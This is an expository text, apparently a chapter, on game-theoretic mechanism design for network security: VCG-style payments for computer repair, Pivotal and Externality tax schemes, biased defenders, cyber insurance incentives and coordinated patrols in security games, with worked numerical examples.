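A large fine can discourage honest devices from leading if the checkers make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly accuse an honest leader 15% of the time. With a fine of 10, A's expected gain from leading honestly is 0.85 × 5 − 0.15 × 10 − 3 = −0.25, so A's owner would rather overstate its cost and let B lead. For this reason, *A game-theoretic intrusion detection model for mobile ad hoc networks* has the checkers pool their judgements to reduce false alarms. They also check in stages, because checking uses up batteries too. In the paper's experiments, groups with selfish devices inspected significantly fewer packets over time.

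### Which computer to repair first

In the leader election, owners exaggerate how badly off they are to avoid a job. Owners competing for a repair crew have the same reason to exaggerate as the warehouse manager who wanted the response team, but they sometimes have a reason to hide a problem.

In *A Dynamic Incentive Mechanism for Security in Networks of Interdependent Agents*, Farhadi, Tavafoghi and colleagues (2017) model a network manager who can treat one computer per period. Each computer is either safe or unsafe, and only its owner knows which. A safe computer can become unsafe through an outside attack or infection from an unsafe neighbour. Treatment makes an unsafe computer safe with probability *h*. It also blocks an outside attack in that period with the same probability, but doesn't stop infection from neighbours. An untreated unsafe computer stays unsafe.

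An owner's value in each period is

*v = θ + α × (share of neighbours that are safe)*

where *θ* is 1 if the owner's computer is safe and 0 if not, and *α* is a number between 0 and 1. The second term counts only if the computer is safe or under treatment. So the value of a repair to its owner depends partly on the neighbours' states, which the owner cannot see. Economists call such values *interdependent*.

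Standard VCG payments fail here. They depend on the total value that the other participants get, which in the earlier auctions came from those participants' own reports. In this case, the manager needs X's report to work out what X's neighbours get.

Suppose that X is an unsafe office computer and the only neighbour of Y, which is safe, and that *α* is 0.5. A busy server elsewhere in the network is also unsafe, and the manager will treat it first whatever X's owner says. If X's owner reports that X is unsafe, the manager calculates Y's value as 1. If the owner claims that X is safe, the manager calculates 1.5 and pays X's owner 0.5 more. The owner loses nothing by lying, because X would not have been treated this period anyway, and the owner can tell the truth next period, when the manager is free.

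With interdependent values, designers also have to accept a weaker guarantee of honesty. *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018) points out that telling the truth can't be the best strategy for every possible set of reports from the others, because one participant's false report could make the auctioneer overcharge another. Designers therefore usually aim for a mechanism in which honesty is best as long as the others are honest too, whatever private information those others hold.

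Even this is hard to combine with efficiency. Nath, Zoeter and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, cite a result that an efficient mechanism of this kind must be constant, making the same decision whatever people report. They avoid this result for decisions that repeat over time, but they assume that each participant's type changes independently of the others'. Security states break that assumption because infections spread between computers.

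### Checking a report against what happens next

Farhadi and colleagues make use of the spread of infection. If X is unsafe today, its neighbours are more likely to be unsafe tomorrow, so their reports tomorrow are evidence about X today. The mechanism works in four steps:

1. Every owner reports whether their computer is safe.
2. The manager treats the computer that would be the best choice if all the reports were true.
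3. In the next period, the owners report again. If all the computers that X can infect report that they are unsafe, the manager infers that X was unsafe. Otherwise the manager infers that X was safe.
4. The manager pays X's owner an amount based on that inference, the other owners' earlier reports and the treatment decision, but not on what X's owner said.

The second step is a planning problem. Standard methods can solve it for small networks, but *n* computers have 2^*n* possible combinations of states. Farhadi and her co-authors proved that, in a ring of four computers, the manager should start at one end of the shortest run of unsafe computers if there are no outside attacks, treatment always works and the infection probability is at most one half. Their numerical results suggest that the same rule works in larger rings if infection is unlikely enough. Under this rule, one false report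 could send the manager to the wrong part of the ring.

The payments in the fourth step come from a pair of equations. Suppose that Y faces an outside attack with probability 0.2 and catches an infection from an unsafe X with probability 0.5. If X is safe, Y stays safe with probability 0.8. If X is unsafe, that falls to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The manager wants X's owner to receive, on average, exactly what Y's owner gets: 1.5 if X is safe and 1 if it isn't. (Discounting and the rest of the network are left out here.) Let *R₁* be the payment if Y reports safe next period and *R₀* the payment if Y reports unsafe. Then

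*0.8R₁ + 0.2R₀ = 1.5*

*0.4R₁ + 0.6R₀ = 1*

The solution is *R₁* = 1.75 and *R₀* = 0.5. X's owner can no longer collect the extra 0.5 by claiming to be safe, because the claim is not used to calculate the payment. It can affect only whom the manager treats. The owner's own value plus the expected payment equals the two owners' combined value, so the owner does best when the manager chooses the best treatment for the network. The manager needs an honest report to make that choice.

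Y's next report gives no information about X's state in one case, when Y is already unsafe and the manager leaves it alone. Y will then still be unsafe next period, whatever X's state. But Y's owner also gets nothing from a safe neighbour in this case, because the second term of the value formula counts only for computers that are safe or under treatment. The payment to X's owner therefore doesn't need to depend on X's state, and the equations still have a solution.

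The payments become more extreme as the connection between the computers weakens. If the infection probability were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the manager would have to pay X's owner 4 when Y reports safe and charge 8.5 when Y reports unsafe. The owner would still receive an average of 1.5 if X is safe and 1 if it is unsafe. But the owner of a safe computer would face the charge one time in five because of attacks on Y unrelated to X. The manager could spread each payment over many periods so that luck averages out, although impatient owners would then need larger instalments.

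### What the theorems guarantee

Farhadi and colleagues proved that this mechanism maximises the network's expected total value over time, that honest reporting is best for each owner if the others are honest, and that every owner expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying out. The manager must know the network's links, all the attack and infection probabilities, how well treatment works and how much owners value safe neighbours.

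Errors in these figures distort the incentives. If the manager believes that X infects Y with probability 0.5 when the true figure is 0.25, the owner of an unsafe X expects a payment of 0.6 × 1.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.25 instead of 1. Making X safe would then raise the expected payment by only 0.25, half of what a safe X is worth to Y's owner in that period.

The mechanism also runs a large deficit, because it pays every owner the total value that the others get. In a ring of four safe computers with *α* at 0.5, each owner's value is 1.5 per period, so each receives 4.5 and the manager pays out 18. Farhadi and her co-authors therefore charge each owner a joining fee equal to the average subsidy that the other owners can expect. The fee doesn't depend on the owner's own reports, so it doesn't change the incentives, and the budget balances on average. A second theorem shows that owners will still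 join if they are patient enough.

The fee could be very large. With a discount factor of 0.99, meaning that owners value a dollar next period at 99 cents today, a payment of 4.5 every period is worth 450 up front. The owner's own benefit from the network is worth only 150. In a similar network of *n* safe computers, the fee would be *n* − 1 times the owner's total benefit. Most of the fee would come back as subsidies, but only an owner with a lot of cash or credit could pay it.

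Navabi and Nayyar, in *A Dynamic Mechanism for Security Management in Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, extend the approach to other models, including one where unsafe computers sometimes recover on their own. For computers that are either safe or unsafe, they show that suitable payments exist whenever the probabilities of the neighbours' next reports depend on whether the computer was safe. They also note that honest reporting may not be the only equilibrium.

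Their treatment of voluntary participation assumes that owners decide once, at the start, whether to join, and that if any owner refuses, the manager permanently stops protecting everyone. This removes the temptation to stay out and benefit from the neighbours' protection, but in a network of a hundred computers, one refusal would leave the other 99 undefended. A manager who wants to protect the network would have a strong reason not to carry out this threat, and owners who expected that could refuse to pay. Neither paper tests its mechanism on a real network.

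### When a node is malicious

The repair mechanism relies on owners to report that their computers are unsafe. If an intruder controls the software that sends the report, the intruder will claim that the computer is safe and won't care about payments to the owner. The owner may not know about the intrusion, although under the model's assumptions owners always know the state of their own computers.

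In the example with X and Y, the manager would then see Y become unsafe more often than expected. The mechanism then pays X's owner less but never sends a repair crew to X, because it chooses treatments from the current reports alone. If X was equally likely to be safe or unsafe at the start, and Y then goes from safe to unsafe, the chance that X was unsafe rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, which would justify the manager inspecting X. But the theorems no longer apply once later reports also influence who gets treatment, and a malicious Y could use those reports to send the crew to the wrong place.

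Under the original rules, a malicious Y can already hurt X's owner by falsely reporting itself unsafe. This cuts the payment to X's owner from 1.75 to 0.5 or, with the weaker connection, turns a payment of 4 into a charge of 8.5. The false report may also draw the treatment away from a computer that needs it. Y's own payment for the period does not depend on its report. A selfish owner would still avoid this lie, because wasting the treatment lowers the network's total value and with it the owner's later subsidies, but an intruder would want the treatment to be wasted.

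Leader election has the opposite weakness, because an intruder may want the job. If an intruder takes over device C, whose true cost is 8, and reports a cost of 1, C wins the election and receives 3. The device's owner would lose 5 by doing this, but the intruder is using someone else's battery and, as leader, can ignore an accomplice's traffic. Only the checkers could stop this, and an intruder could control some of them too.

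Chorppath, Alpcan and Boche, in *Adversarial Behavior in Network Games*, study network users who range from altruistic to selfish to malicious. They measure the effect of malicious users with a "Price of Malice" and modify pricing schemes and auctions in response. Changing the price can restrain a malicious user who cares about the bill, but it has much less effect on an intruder using someone else's device, because the owner pays.

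## Taxes and subsidies when one party's security protects others

In the repair problem, a manager decided which computer to treat. Firms that share a network usually have no such manager, and each buys its own protection. They tend to buy too little, because part of the benefit goes to others. Naghizadeh and Liu, in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, write firm *i*'s total cost as

*g_i(x) = f_i(x) + h_i(x_i)*

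where *x* lists every firm's investment in security, *f_i* is the loss firm *i* expects from attacks, and *h_i* is what it spends. The loss depends on everyone's investment, but the spending depends only on the firm's own. A firm that minimises its own *g_i* ignores what its investment does to the *f* of its neighbours.

Suppose a software supplier has four clients. An intruder in the supplier's systems can move to any client, and an intruder in a client's systems can reach the supplier but not the other clients. Without protection, each of the five firms expects to lose $1 million a year. Protection costs $100,000 a unit, and a firm protected by *z* units expects to lose $1 million × *e^(−z)*. The supplier's units protect all five firms, while a client's units protect only that client and the supplier.

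In one equilibrium, the supplier buys 2.30 units for $230,000, which reduces its expected loss to $100,000. It stops there because more protection would cost it more than it would save. Each client also expects to lose $100,000 and has no reason to buy anything. Yet a little more protection at the supplier would save the five firms together almost five times its price. Their total cost is lowest when the supplier buys 3.91 units for $391,000 and every firm expects to lose $20,000. The total falls from $730,000 to $491,000, but the supplier's own cost rises from $330,000 to $411,000, so somebody has to pay the supplier to buy the extra protection.

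### The Pivotal mechanism

The Pivotal mechanism is the VCG rule applied to security, with costs in place of values. Firm *i*'s tax is

*t_i = Σ_{j≠i} g_j(x\*) − Σ_{j≠i} g_j(x̂^i)*

Here *x\** is the set of investments with the lowest total cost, and a negative tax is a subsidy. The investments *x̂^i* are those the firms would make if *i* left. The remaining firms would choose what is best for them as a group, and *i* would choose what is best for itself. Naghizadeh and Liu call this outcome the *exit equilibrium*.

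With the supplier in the scheme, the four clients expect to lose $80,000 between them. If the supplier left, they would expect to lose $400,000, so it receives the difference of $320,000. Each client pays about $2,300. The regulator runs a deficit of $311,000, more than the $239,000 that the scheme saves the five firms.

Every firm is willing to join. Adding the tax to firm *i*'s own cost gives

*g_i(x\*) + t_i = Σ_j g_j(x\*) − Σ_{j≠i} g_j(x̂^i) ≤ g_i(x̂^i)*

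The inequality holds because *x\** minimises total cost, so the total at *x̂^i* cannot be lower. The right-hand side is the cost the firm would bear outside the scheme.

Each firm has to report its whole cost function to the regulator, meaning how its losses respond to everyone's investment and what its own protection costs. In the auctions, a bidder could not affect the part of its VCG payment that was calculated as if it were absent. Here that part depends on what the firm would do if it left the scheme, and if the regulator has to work this out from the firm's own report, the firm can gain by lying. For example, a supplier that claimed to lose nothing in an attack would seem certain to buy no protection if it left. Each client would then have to spend heavily to protect itself, so the supplier's subsidy would rise from $320,000 to about $1.2 million. Naghizadeh and Liu avoid this problem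 by assuming full information, so that everyone can predict what a firm would do if it left.

### The Externality mechanism

The Externality mechanism, which Naghizadeh and Liu adapt from work by Hurwicz, never runs a deficit. Each firm proposes an investment for every firm and a price for each of those investments. The regulator averages the proposed investments, arranges the firms in a circle, and sets each firm's tax using prices proposed by the next two firms. A firm also pays a penalty for disagreeing with the next firm's proposed investments and receives the penalty that the next firm pays. Every amount appears once as a charge and once as a credit, so the taxes sum to zero.

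In equilibrium, the firms choose the investments with the lowest total cost, and firm *i*'s tax is

*t_i = −Σ_j x_j\* ∂f_i/∂x_j(x\*) − x_i\* h_i′(x_i\*)*

The first part charges the firm for the protection it gets, pricing each unit at what one more would save that firm. The second part refunds the firm for the units it provides itself, pricing each at the cost of the last one. At the optimum, one more unit at the supplier would reduce each firm's loss at a rate of $20,000, so each client pays about $78,000 for the supplier's 3.91 units. The supplier owes the same amount but gets a refund of $391,000, so it receives $313,000 on balance. Each of the five firms ends up with a cost of about $98,000.

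The regulator doesn't need to know any firm's cost function. But the mechanism isn't truthful in the way a second-price auction is, because a firm's best proposal depends on what the others propose. The firms have to find the equilibrium, and the theory assumes they know enough about one another to do so.

Each client is slightly better off than it was without the scheme, when its cost was $100,000. But a client does much better if it leaves while the others stay. The four remaining clients still want the supplier to buy 3.69 units, so the client that left has an expected loss of $25,000 and pays no tax. Every client would therefore rather be the one that stays out.

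### Why no tax can guarantee both

A different tax would not solve this. Naghizadeh and Liu prove that no tax scheme can guarantee the lowest total cost, voluntary participation and budget balance in every security problem. One of their counterexamples is a star network, like the supplier and its clients, with *N* firms, losses of *exp(−z)* and a cost of *c* < 1 per unit of protection. For the proof, they calculate the largest tax each firm would accept.

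1. Total cost is lowest when only the supplier invests and *N exp(−x₁) = c*. It buys *ln(N/c)* units, and each firm expects to lose *c/N*.
2. If the supplier leaves, it buys *ln(1/c)* units for its own benefit and expects to lose *c*. It therefore stays only if *t₁ ≤ [c + c ln(1/c)] − [c/N + c ln(N/c)] = c(1 − 1/N − ln N)*.
3. If a client leaves, the supplier buys *ln((N − 1)/c)* units for the remaining group. The client buys nothing and expects to lose *c/(N − 1)*. It therefore stays only if *t_j ≤ c/(N − 1) − c/N = c/(N(N − 1))*.

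There are *N* − 1 clients, so together they would pay at most *c/N*. Adding the supplier's limit gives

*Σ t_i ≤ c(1 − ln N)*

The natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.10, so the total is negative with three or more firms. In the example, the supplier needs at least $81,000 and each client would pay at most $5,000, which leaves a gap of $61,000. The argument does not depend on how the taxes are calculated, so it applies to every scheme.

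In a second exit equilibrium, the supplier leaves and buys nothing while every client protects itself. The supplier would then be almost completely safe, so it would demand an even larger subsidy to stay.

The clients offer so little because security is *non-excludable*. The supplier can't protect itself well against intruders heading for three of its clients and badly against those heading for the fourth. Each client gains $80,000 from the scheme but would lose only $5,000 of that if it alone left. The same taxes can work where the organiser can exclude outsiders. In a cellular network, for example, the operator can refuse transmission power to a phone whose owner won't pay, and the Externality mechanism then satisfies both conditions.

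The other counterexample approximates a *weakest-link* network, in which an intruder gets in through the least protected firm and can then reach all the others. The approximation replaces the minimum investment with a smooth function that becomes more accurate as a parameter *ρ* increases. A deficit is unavoidable if there are more than *e^ρ 2^(1−ρ)* firms, which means at least 3 firms when *ρ* is 1, 10 when it is 5 and 44 when it is 10. Below this threshold, the Externality mechanism meets both conditions. The star is the more convincing example because the threshold for the weakest-link network rises as the approximation improves.

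### Where both conditions can hold

The theorem rules out a guarantee for every network, but a mechanism can still meet both conditions on some networks. Naghizadeh and Liu study firms whose losses depend on a weighted sum of everyone's investment, where a firm's own investment has weight *a* and each other firm's has weight 1. Neither mechanism ever meets both conditions when *a* is greater than 1, but each sometimes does when *a* is less than 1, so that a firm depends more on each other firm's investment than on its own.

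Suppose three identical firms each have *a* = 0.5 and an unprotected loss of $1 million, and protection costs $20,000 a unit. Under the Externality scheme, each firm's cost is about $47,000, and none pays any tax because they are identical. If one firm leaves, there are three equilibria. The other two may stop investing, leaving the outsider to buy enough protection for everyone at a total cost of $169,000. They may only cut back, leaving the outsider to buy most of the protection, with a total cost of $101,000. Or they may keep investing while the outsider buys nothing and has a cost of only $3,000. A firm will therefore join if it expects the others to stop or cut back when it stays out, but not if it expects them to keep investing. However, firms that stopped or cut back would be relying for protection on the firm that had just left.

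A scheme can also work by moving money from firms that can do little to protect themselves to firms that can do more. In a simulation with ten firms, eight had a weight above 1 on their own investment. When the other two had a weight of 0.1, they would have had to invest heavily if they left, and the Pivotal mechanism ran a surplus. When their weight was 0.9, they could rely on the others whether or not they joined, and the mechanism ran a deficit.

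Among firms that depend mainly on themselves, the deficits shrink as the firms become less connected. But such firms already invest nearly the right amount, so a scheme would benefit them less. Naghizadeh and Liu conclude that the networks that would benefit most from a scheme need the largest subsidies.

### Defenders who misjudge probabilities

These models assume that firms judge risks correctly. *TASHAROK* (Abdallah, Woods and colleagues, 2022) studies tax schemes for defenders who misjudge them. It represents a system as an *attack graph*, in which points are assets and arrows show how an intruder can move from one to another. If the defenders invest *x* in blocking a step, the intruder succeeds at it with probability *p⁰ exp(−sx)*, where *p⁰* is the probability without investment and *s* measures how effective investment is. The intruder takes the path most likely to succeed. Each defender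 has a fixed budget to divide among the steps.

People tend to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. Abdallah and his co-authors represent this with a standard formula from behavioural economics, which turns a true probability *p* into a perceived one:

*w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α)*

When *α* is 1, the defender perceives the true probability. At 0.4, the strongest bias tested, a 1% chance feels like 16% and a 90% chance feels like 67%.

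This bias leads defenders to spread their money too thinly. Suppose that an intruder must complete two steps, each certain to succeed without investment, and that the defender has 8 units to spend. If *s* is 1, the intruder's true chance of success is *exp(−8)*, or 0.03%, however the defender divides the units. When *α* is 0.5, the defender perceives this chance as 5.9% if all the units go to one step and 1.8% if they are split evenly. The defender therefore splits them, even if the first step also leads to other defenders' assets and money spent there would protect everyone.

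In one small example, the combined expected loss of two biased defenders was up to 205 times as high as under a planner who saw the probabilities correctly. It was 30 times as high as under a planner with the same bias.

Abdallah and colleagues also simulated four larger systems with two defenders each. The first combines a solar generator with a charging station for electric vehicles. The second is an industrial control system whose two halves share a corporate network and an equipment vendor. The other two are an online shop and an internet telephone network. The table shows the ratio of the defenders' total expected loss without coordination to their total expected loss at the social optimum. The figures for unbiased defenders come from the paper's comparison with earlier methods.

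| System | Strongly biased defenders (*α* = 0.4) | Unbiased defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Solar generator and charging station | 3 | 1.0 |
| Industrial control | 180 | 2.3 |
| Online shop | 450 | 1.04 |
| Internet telephony | 390 | 1.7 |

Most of the benefit for biased defenders comes from correcting their mistakes rather than from making them consider one another. In the online shop, coordination reduces unbiased defenders' loss only from 47.0 to 45.0. Good advice on where to spend money might achieve nearly as much there as a tax.

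It is also unclear whether a tax would correct the mistakes. The large ratios compare biased defenders with an optimum based on true probabilities. But the taxes in the model depend on the costs defenders perceive, and in the small example, a planner who shared their bias achieved much less.

The taxes have the same budget problem. In the control system, the VCG mechanism runs a deficit because it pays both defenders for making each other safer. The Externality mechanism charges both of them, but Abdallah and his co-authors show that it can also run a deficit in some attack graphs. They prove that a more biased defender pays more under the Externality mechanism if no attack step has more than about a 37% chance of success, because the defender overvalues the protection it gets from others' investments.

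The charts show VCG payments of at most $1.5 million per defender in the control system and $20,000 in the online shop, compared with $8 million and $40,000 under the Externality mechanism. The Externality amounts may be too high, because the general formula for that tax multiplies by the loss twice, while the paper's worked example multiplies by it only once.

No defender in any of the four systems would willingly pay more than $60,000. Even this figure overstates what they would pay, because the paper compares joining the scheme with having no scheme at all, rather than with leaving while the others stay. By the paper's easier test, the supplier's clients would each have paid up to $80,000 instead of $5,000.

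Biased defenders seem willing to pay more when the calculation uses their true losses, because they do so badly on their own. A defender who misjudges probabilities would not know how badly it was doing, so it might not be willing to pay that much.

### Compulsion, subsidies and cost-sharing

If firms have to join, the Externality mechanism can achieve the lowest total cost without a deficit. A government could make membership a condition of doing business with it. A memo from the Washington think tank FDD (2019) suggested studying a requirement for all of the roughly 100,000 US government contractors to buy cyber insurance, with basic policies starting at $1,000. A proposal for mandatory cyber insurance followed in California in 2020. Such rules would bring firms into a scheme, but only well-designed premiums would make them take into account how their security affects other firms.

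An outside subsidy could keep membership voluntary. In the star network, the smallest subsidy that works is *c*(ln *N* − 1), while the scheme saves the firms *c*(*N* − 1 − ln *N*). The subsidy is about a quarter of the saving with five firms and less than 4% with a hundred. A government could reasonably pay this subsidy, but only if it knew the largest tax each firm would accept. The Pivotal mechanism, which pays firms for everything they contribute, needs a subsidy larger than the saving in both cases.

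Within an organisation, headquarters can pay for security out of a fixed budget. In *Incentive Games and Mechanisms for Risk Management*, Alpcan describes a risk manager who subsidises each unit of a division's security investment. Divisions asked how much they value security would exaggerate to get more money, so the manager observes how much they invest instead. If a unit of security costs 10 and the subsidy is 4, a division that stops after five units must value the next one at about 6. The manager can use this to adjust the subsidies. A patient division might still underinvest at first to get a larger subsidy later.

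Partner firms may be able to share the costs of security without a regulator. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan (2023), in *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks*, consider risks that pass between partners, such as contaminated food or stolen data. A firm can either secure its links to its partners or help them remove the risk at its source. They propose a fair and stable way to split the cost, which pairs of partners can carry out between themselves. When firms have similar costs, such a split always exists if the network has no dense clusters of connected firms, but clusters that are dense enough make it impossible. They tested the idea on food manufacturing alliances formed between 2006 and 2020, using simulated costs.

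### Insurance that rewards security

An insurer could do much of a regulator's job by charging lower premiums to firms that protect themselves. The usual worry is *moral hazard*, where insured firms take less care. If an insurer covers half of the supplier's losses at a premium that doesn't depend on the supplier's precautions, the supplier buys 1.61 units of protection instead of 2.30.

Khalili, Naghizadeh and Liu (2018), in *Designing Cyber Insurance Policies*, ask whether screening can prevent this. In their model, the insurer measures a client's security effort, with some error, before setting the price. The client pays *p − αS*, where *p* is the base premium, *S* is the measured effort and *α* is the discount per unit of measured effort. The insurer covers a fraction *β* of any loss.

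Better screening leads a single client to make more effort, but never more than it would make uninsured, even if the insurer measures effort perfectly. An uninsured firm that dislikes risk spends money partly to avoid an unpredictable loss. Once the insurer carries some of that risk, the extra spending is no longer worthwhile for either of them.

Without insurance, two connected clients each invest too little in security because they ignore the benefit to the other. An insurer can offer both a contract that rewards more effort, so each gets a safer neighbour as well as cover for its own losses. Khalili and colleagues describe this as selling commitment. It can be profitable for the insurer even if both clients are risk-neutral and would pay nothing extra for ordinary insurance. Under some conditions, this makes the network more secure than it would be without insurance.

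Other models that Khalili and his co-authors review mostly disagree about insurance because they assume different markets:

| Market | Effect on network security |
|---|---|
| Competing insurers, compulsory cover | Often worse, or no improvement |
| Competing insurers who can observe security, voluntary cover | Clients may invest more |
| One insurer seeking the public good, compulsory cover | Can improve |
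| One profit-seeking insurer who can't observe security, voluntary cover | No improvement |

The best results require an insurer that can observe what its clients do, or one that aims to serve the public interest and can make everyone join.

### What insurers do in practice

Most small firms do not buy cyber insurance. The trade journalist Hinton (2026), in *Most Small Firms Still Don't Buy Cyber Cover*, reports an estimate from a consultant at the reinsurer Munich Re that fewer than one in ten small businesses in the UK and Europe buy it. In the US, the share may be 20% to 30%. A survey described in Hinton's *Seventy Percent Now Buy Cyber* (2026) found that 50% of small US businesses and 82% of large ones buy it, but the survey included only people who already bought business insurance.

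Insurers influence the firms they cover. In a survey of 1,132 IT professionals and service providers, compliance or insurance rules prompted security spending as often as attacks did, according to Hinton's *The Control Cyber Insurers Expect Is The One IT Teams Find Hardest* (2026). Insurers have been especially keen on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code, as well as a password. The broker Marsh found that 90% to 100% of applicants in almost every group now say they have it.

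That success has made the question less useful for setting prices. Hinton (2026), in *Insurers Made MFA Standard. Now They Need To Ask Which Kind*, describes a manufacturer that could honestly have answered yes on the form because it required a second factor on every account. However, it allowed codes sent by text message. An attacker took over the finance chief's account, and the firm lost £150,000.

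*Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) points out that applicants may also give misleading answers, and argues for using signs of risk that an insurer can observe from outside. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) discusses another approach, tying premiums to minimum protection and enforcing it through audits and penalties. Insurers have moved in this direction. In *Cyber rates are falling but insurers are asking harder questions*, Rosanes (2026) reports that they increasingly want documents showing that a firm has improved its security, rather than answers to a questionnaire.

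It is harder to tell whether this prevents losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares insurers' *loss ratios*, the share of premiums paid out in claims. Over eight years, the best quarter of cyber insurers had loss ratios that were on average 29% lower than the market's. The gap between the best and worst quarters grew from 53 points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks surged. The paper argues that pricing alone can't explain such differences, so careful selection, required controls and advice must also be working.

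But an insurer can lower its ratio by choosing safer clients without making anyone safer. Some of the gap is also luck, since ranking insurers by their results always produces a best and a worst quarter. The paper acknowledges that most scholars doubt that cyber insurers reduce harm, partly because insurance can encourage criminals.

Market-wide figures don't settle the matter either. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 as a failure to foresee the pandemic's effects, and notes that loss ratios later returned to earlier levels. But the US ratio rose from 48.7% to 53% in 2025, its highest since those losses, according to regulators' figures in Hinton's *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (2026). Claims rose by 20%, while prices fell for eight quarters in a row. Falling prices make it harder for an insurer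 to insist on better security, because a client who objects can look for a cheaper policy elsewhere.

Even a strict insurer has little reason to care about a client's neighbours unless it insures them too. Khalili and his co-authors assume that one insurer covers both firms, so it gains when each makes the other safer. Real markets are more fragmented. If one firm in four bought insurance and ten insurers shared the market equally, the chance that an insured firm's supplier had the same insurer would be only 2.5%. The insurer would then usually be giving a discount for protection that mostly benefited its competitors' clients or uninsured firms.

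## Pooling the patrols of several defenders

Firms that share a network can pay one another. Coast guards, navies and police forces that patrol the same waters usually don't, but they can pool their boats. Suppose two agencies each send a boat to the same pier on half of all nights, choosing the nights independently. At least one boat is there 75% of the time, and on a quarter of nights both are. If the agencies take turns, there is always a boat at the pier, and neither agency sends one more often than before. Gan and colleagues open their 2020 study of pooled patrols with this example. Without coordination, coverage falls as the number of agencies grows. Three that each choose a third of the nights independently protect the pier 70% of the time, and a very large number dividing the nights the same way would protect it about 63% of the time.

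*Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders* (Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge, 2018) gives real cases of several defenders operating in one place. Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia have acted against oil theft in the waters between them, and Sri Lanka and India have acted against illegal fishing in the Palk Strait. The Coast Guard and local police patrol independently at some American ports.

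A single scheduler could plan all the boats' patrols with existing software. But in *Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games*, Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect independent organisations such as the New York Police Department and the Coast Guard to agree to share one. They estimated the loss from separate schedules by simulating two boats with different bases on a map of the port of Boston. Both agencies valued the sites identically, so any loss came only from poor coordination.

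When the sites were similar, the best pair of independent schedules did almost as well as pooling. The ratio of the pooled payoff to the separate one averaged at most 1.04. It rose to 1.43 when the attacker wanted some sites far more than others. However, finding the best pair already takes some coordination. When one agency fixed its schedule as though it were alone and the other then adapted, the worse order of moves gave a ratio of 1.75 for similar sites and 3.35 for unequal ones. The researchers set the worst possible payoff to zero, so 3.35 means that the separate patrols achieved about 30% of the pooled payoff.

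### Two agencies that fear different attacks

Agencies rarely value sites identically. In the example below, a coast guard and a harbour police force have one boat each. Their payoffs depend on which of three sites the attacker chooses and whether a boat is there.

| Attacked site | Coast guard, site unguarded | Coast guard, site guarded | Police, site unguarded | Police, site guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
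| Oil dock | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Ferry terminal | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Marina | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Both agencies want every attack to fail, but each cares more about which site is attacked. The coast guard would rather suffer a successful attack on the ferry terminal than a failed one on the oil dock. Gan and colleagues call such payoffs *non-overlapping*. The attacker values the three sites equally, so he attacks the one with the least coverage.

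When the agencies act alone, the coast guard spends 61.8% of its time at the dock and 38.2% at the terminal. It never guards the marina, because it would like the attacker to go there. The police spend 61.8% of their time at the marina and 38.2% at the terminal, and they never guard the dock for the same reason. The terminal's coverage is 1 − 0.618 × 0.618, which is also 61.8%, so all three sites are equally attractive to the attacker. The attack falls on the terminal, and each agency expects 2.62.

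This balance depends on what the agencies believe the attacker will do when it is indifferent between sites. A single defender can assume that the attacker will choose the site the defender prefers, but two agencies that want different sites attacked can't both be right to assume this. Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge therefore assume that an agency considering a change of patrols expects the attacker to break ties in the way that is worst for that agency. An exact equilibrium may then not exist, but they prove that there are always near-equilibria, in which no agency can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its patrols. They use the limit of these near-equilibria as the uncoordinated result.

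If the agencies pool their boats, they can guard two of the three sites each night, choosing the pair at random. Each site is then guarded 66.7% of the time. The attack is still at the terminal, and each agency expects 2.67.

### What the agencies would ask of a coordinator

A coordinator asks the defenders how they value the sites and then chooses a joint patrol plan. Gan and his co-authors ask four things of it:

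- *Efficiency*: no other plan would make one defender better off without making another worse off.
- *A guarantee*: no defender does worse than it would without coordination. There may be several uncoordinated equilibria, so the strong guarantee promises each defender as much as in its best one, and the weak guarantee only as much as in its worst.
- *Truthfulness*: no defender can gain by misreporting its values.
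- *Obedience*: no defender can gain by ignoring its recommended patrol. The 2020 paper calls this individual rationality, a name that most economists use for voluntary participation.

The strong guarantee can be impossible even without the other three. Suppose there is no ferry terminal, the coast guard stays at the dock, and the police stay at the marina. Both sites have full protection, and the attacker, who in this model always attacks somewhere, is indifferent between them. An attack on the marina is an equilibrium, because the police can neither protect the marina better nor make the dock more tempting. The coast guard gets 5 and the police get 1. An attack on the dock is also an equilibrium, with the payoffs reversed. The strong guarantee would therefore have to give each agency 5, but no plan gives them more than 6 in total.

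### Why honesty clashes with the weak guarantee

If the coordinator knows the agencies' true values, it can always meet the weak guarantee by copying what they would have done separately. But with three or more sites, it can't both meet the guarantee and make truthful reporting each agency's best strategy.

To see why, suppose the police's priorities change so that both agencies most fear an attack on the oil dock. The coast guard would still most prefer an attack on the marina, and the police would now prefer one on the terminal. An agency can always keep the attacker away from one site by leaving its boat there permanently, because the other boat can't fully protect both remaining sites. So without coordination, the attacker never chooses the site that either agency fears most. A coordinator that honours the weak guarantee can't allow an attack there either.

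If both agencies are honest, the coordinator has to choose between the terminal and the marina, and either choice lets one agency gain by lying. Suppose it would choose the terminal. The coast guard can then claim to fear an attack on the terminal most. That claim rules out the terminal and the police's report rules out the dock, which leaves the marina, as the coast guard wanted. If the coordinator would choose the marina instead, the police can gain in the same way by claiming to fear an attack there most.

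Gan and colleagues prove the general result with a theorem about voting. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 showed that if a voting rule allows any of three or more candidates to win, and no voter can ever gain by misstating their preferences, the rule must be a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins. In the patrol problem, the candidates are the sites, and the winner is the site the attacker chooses.

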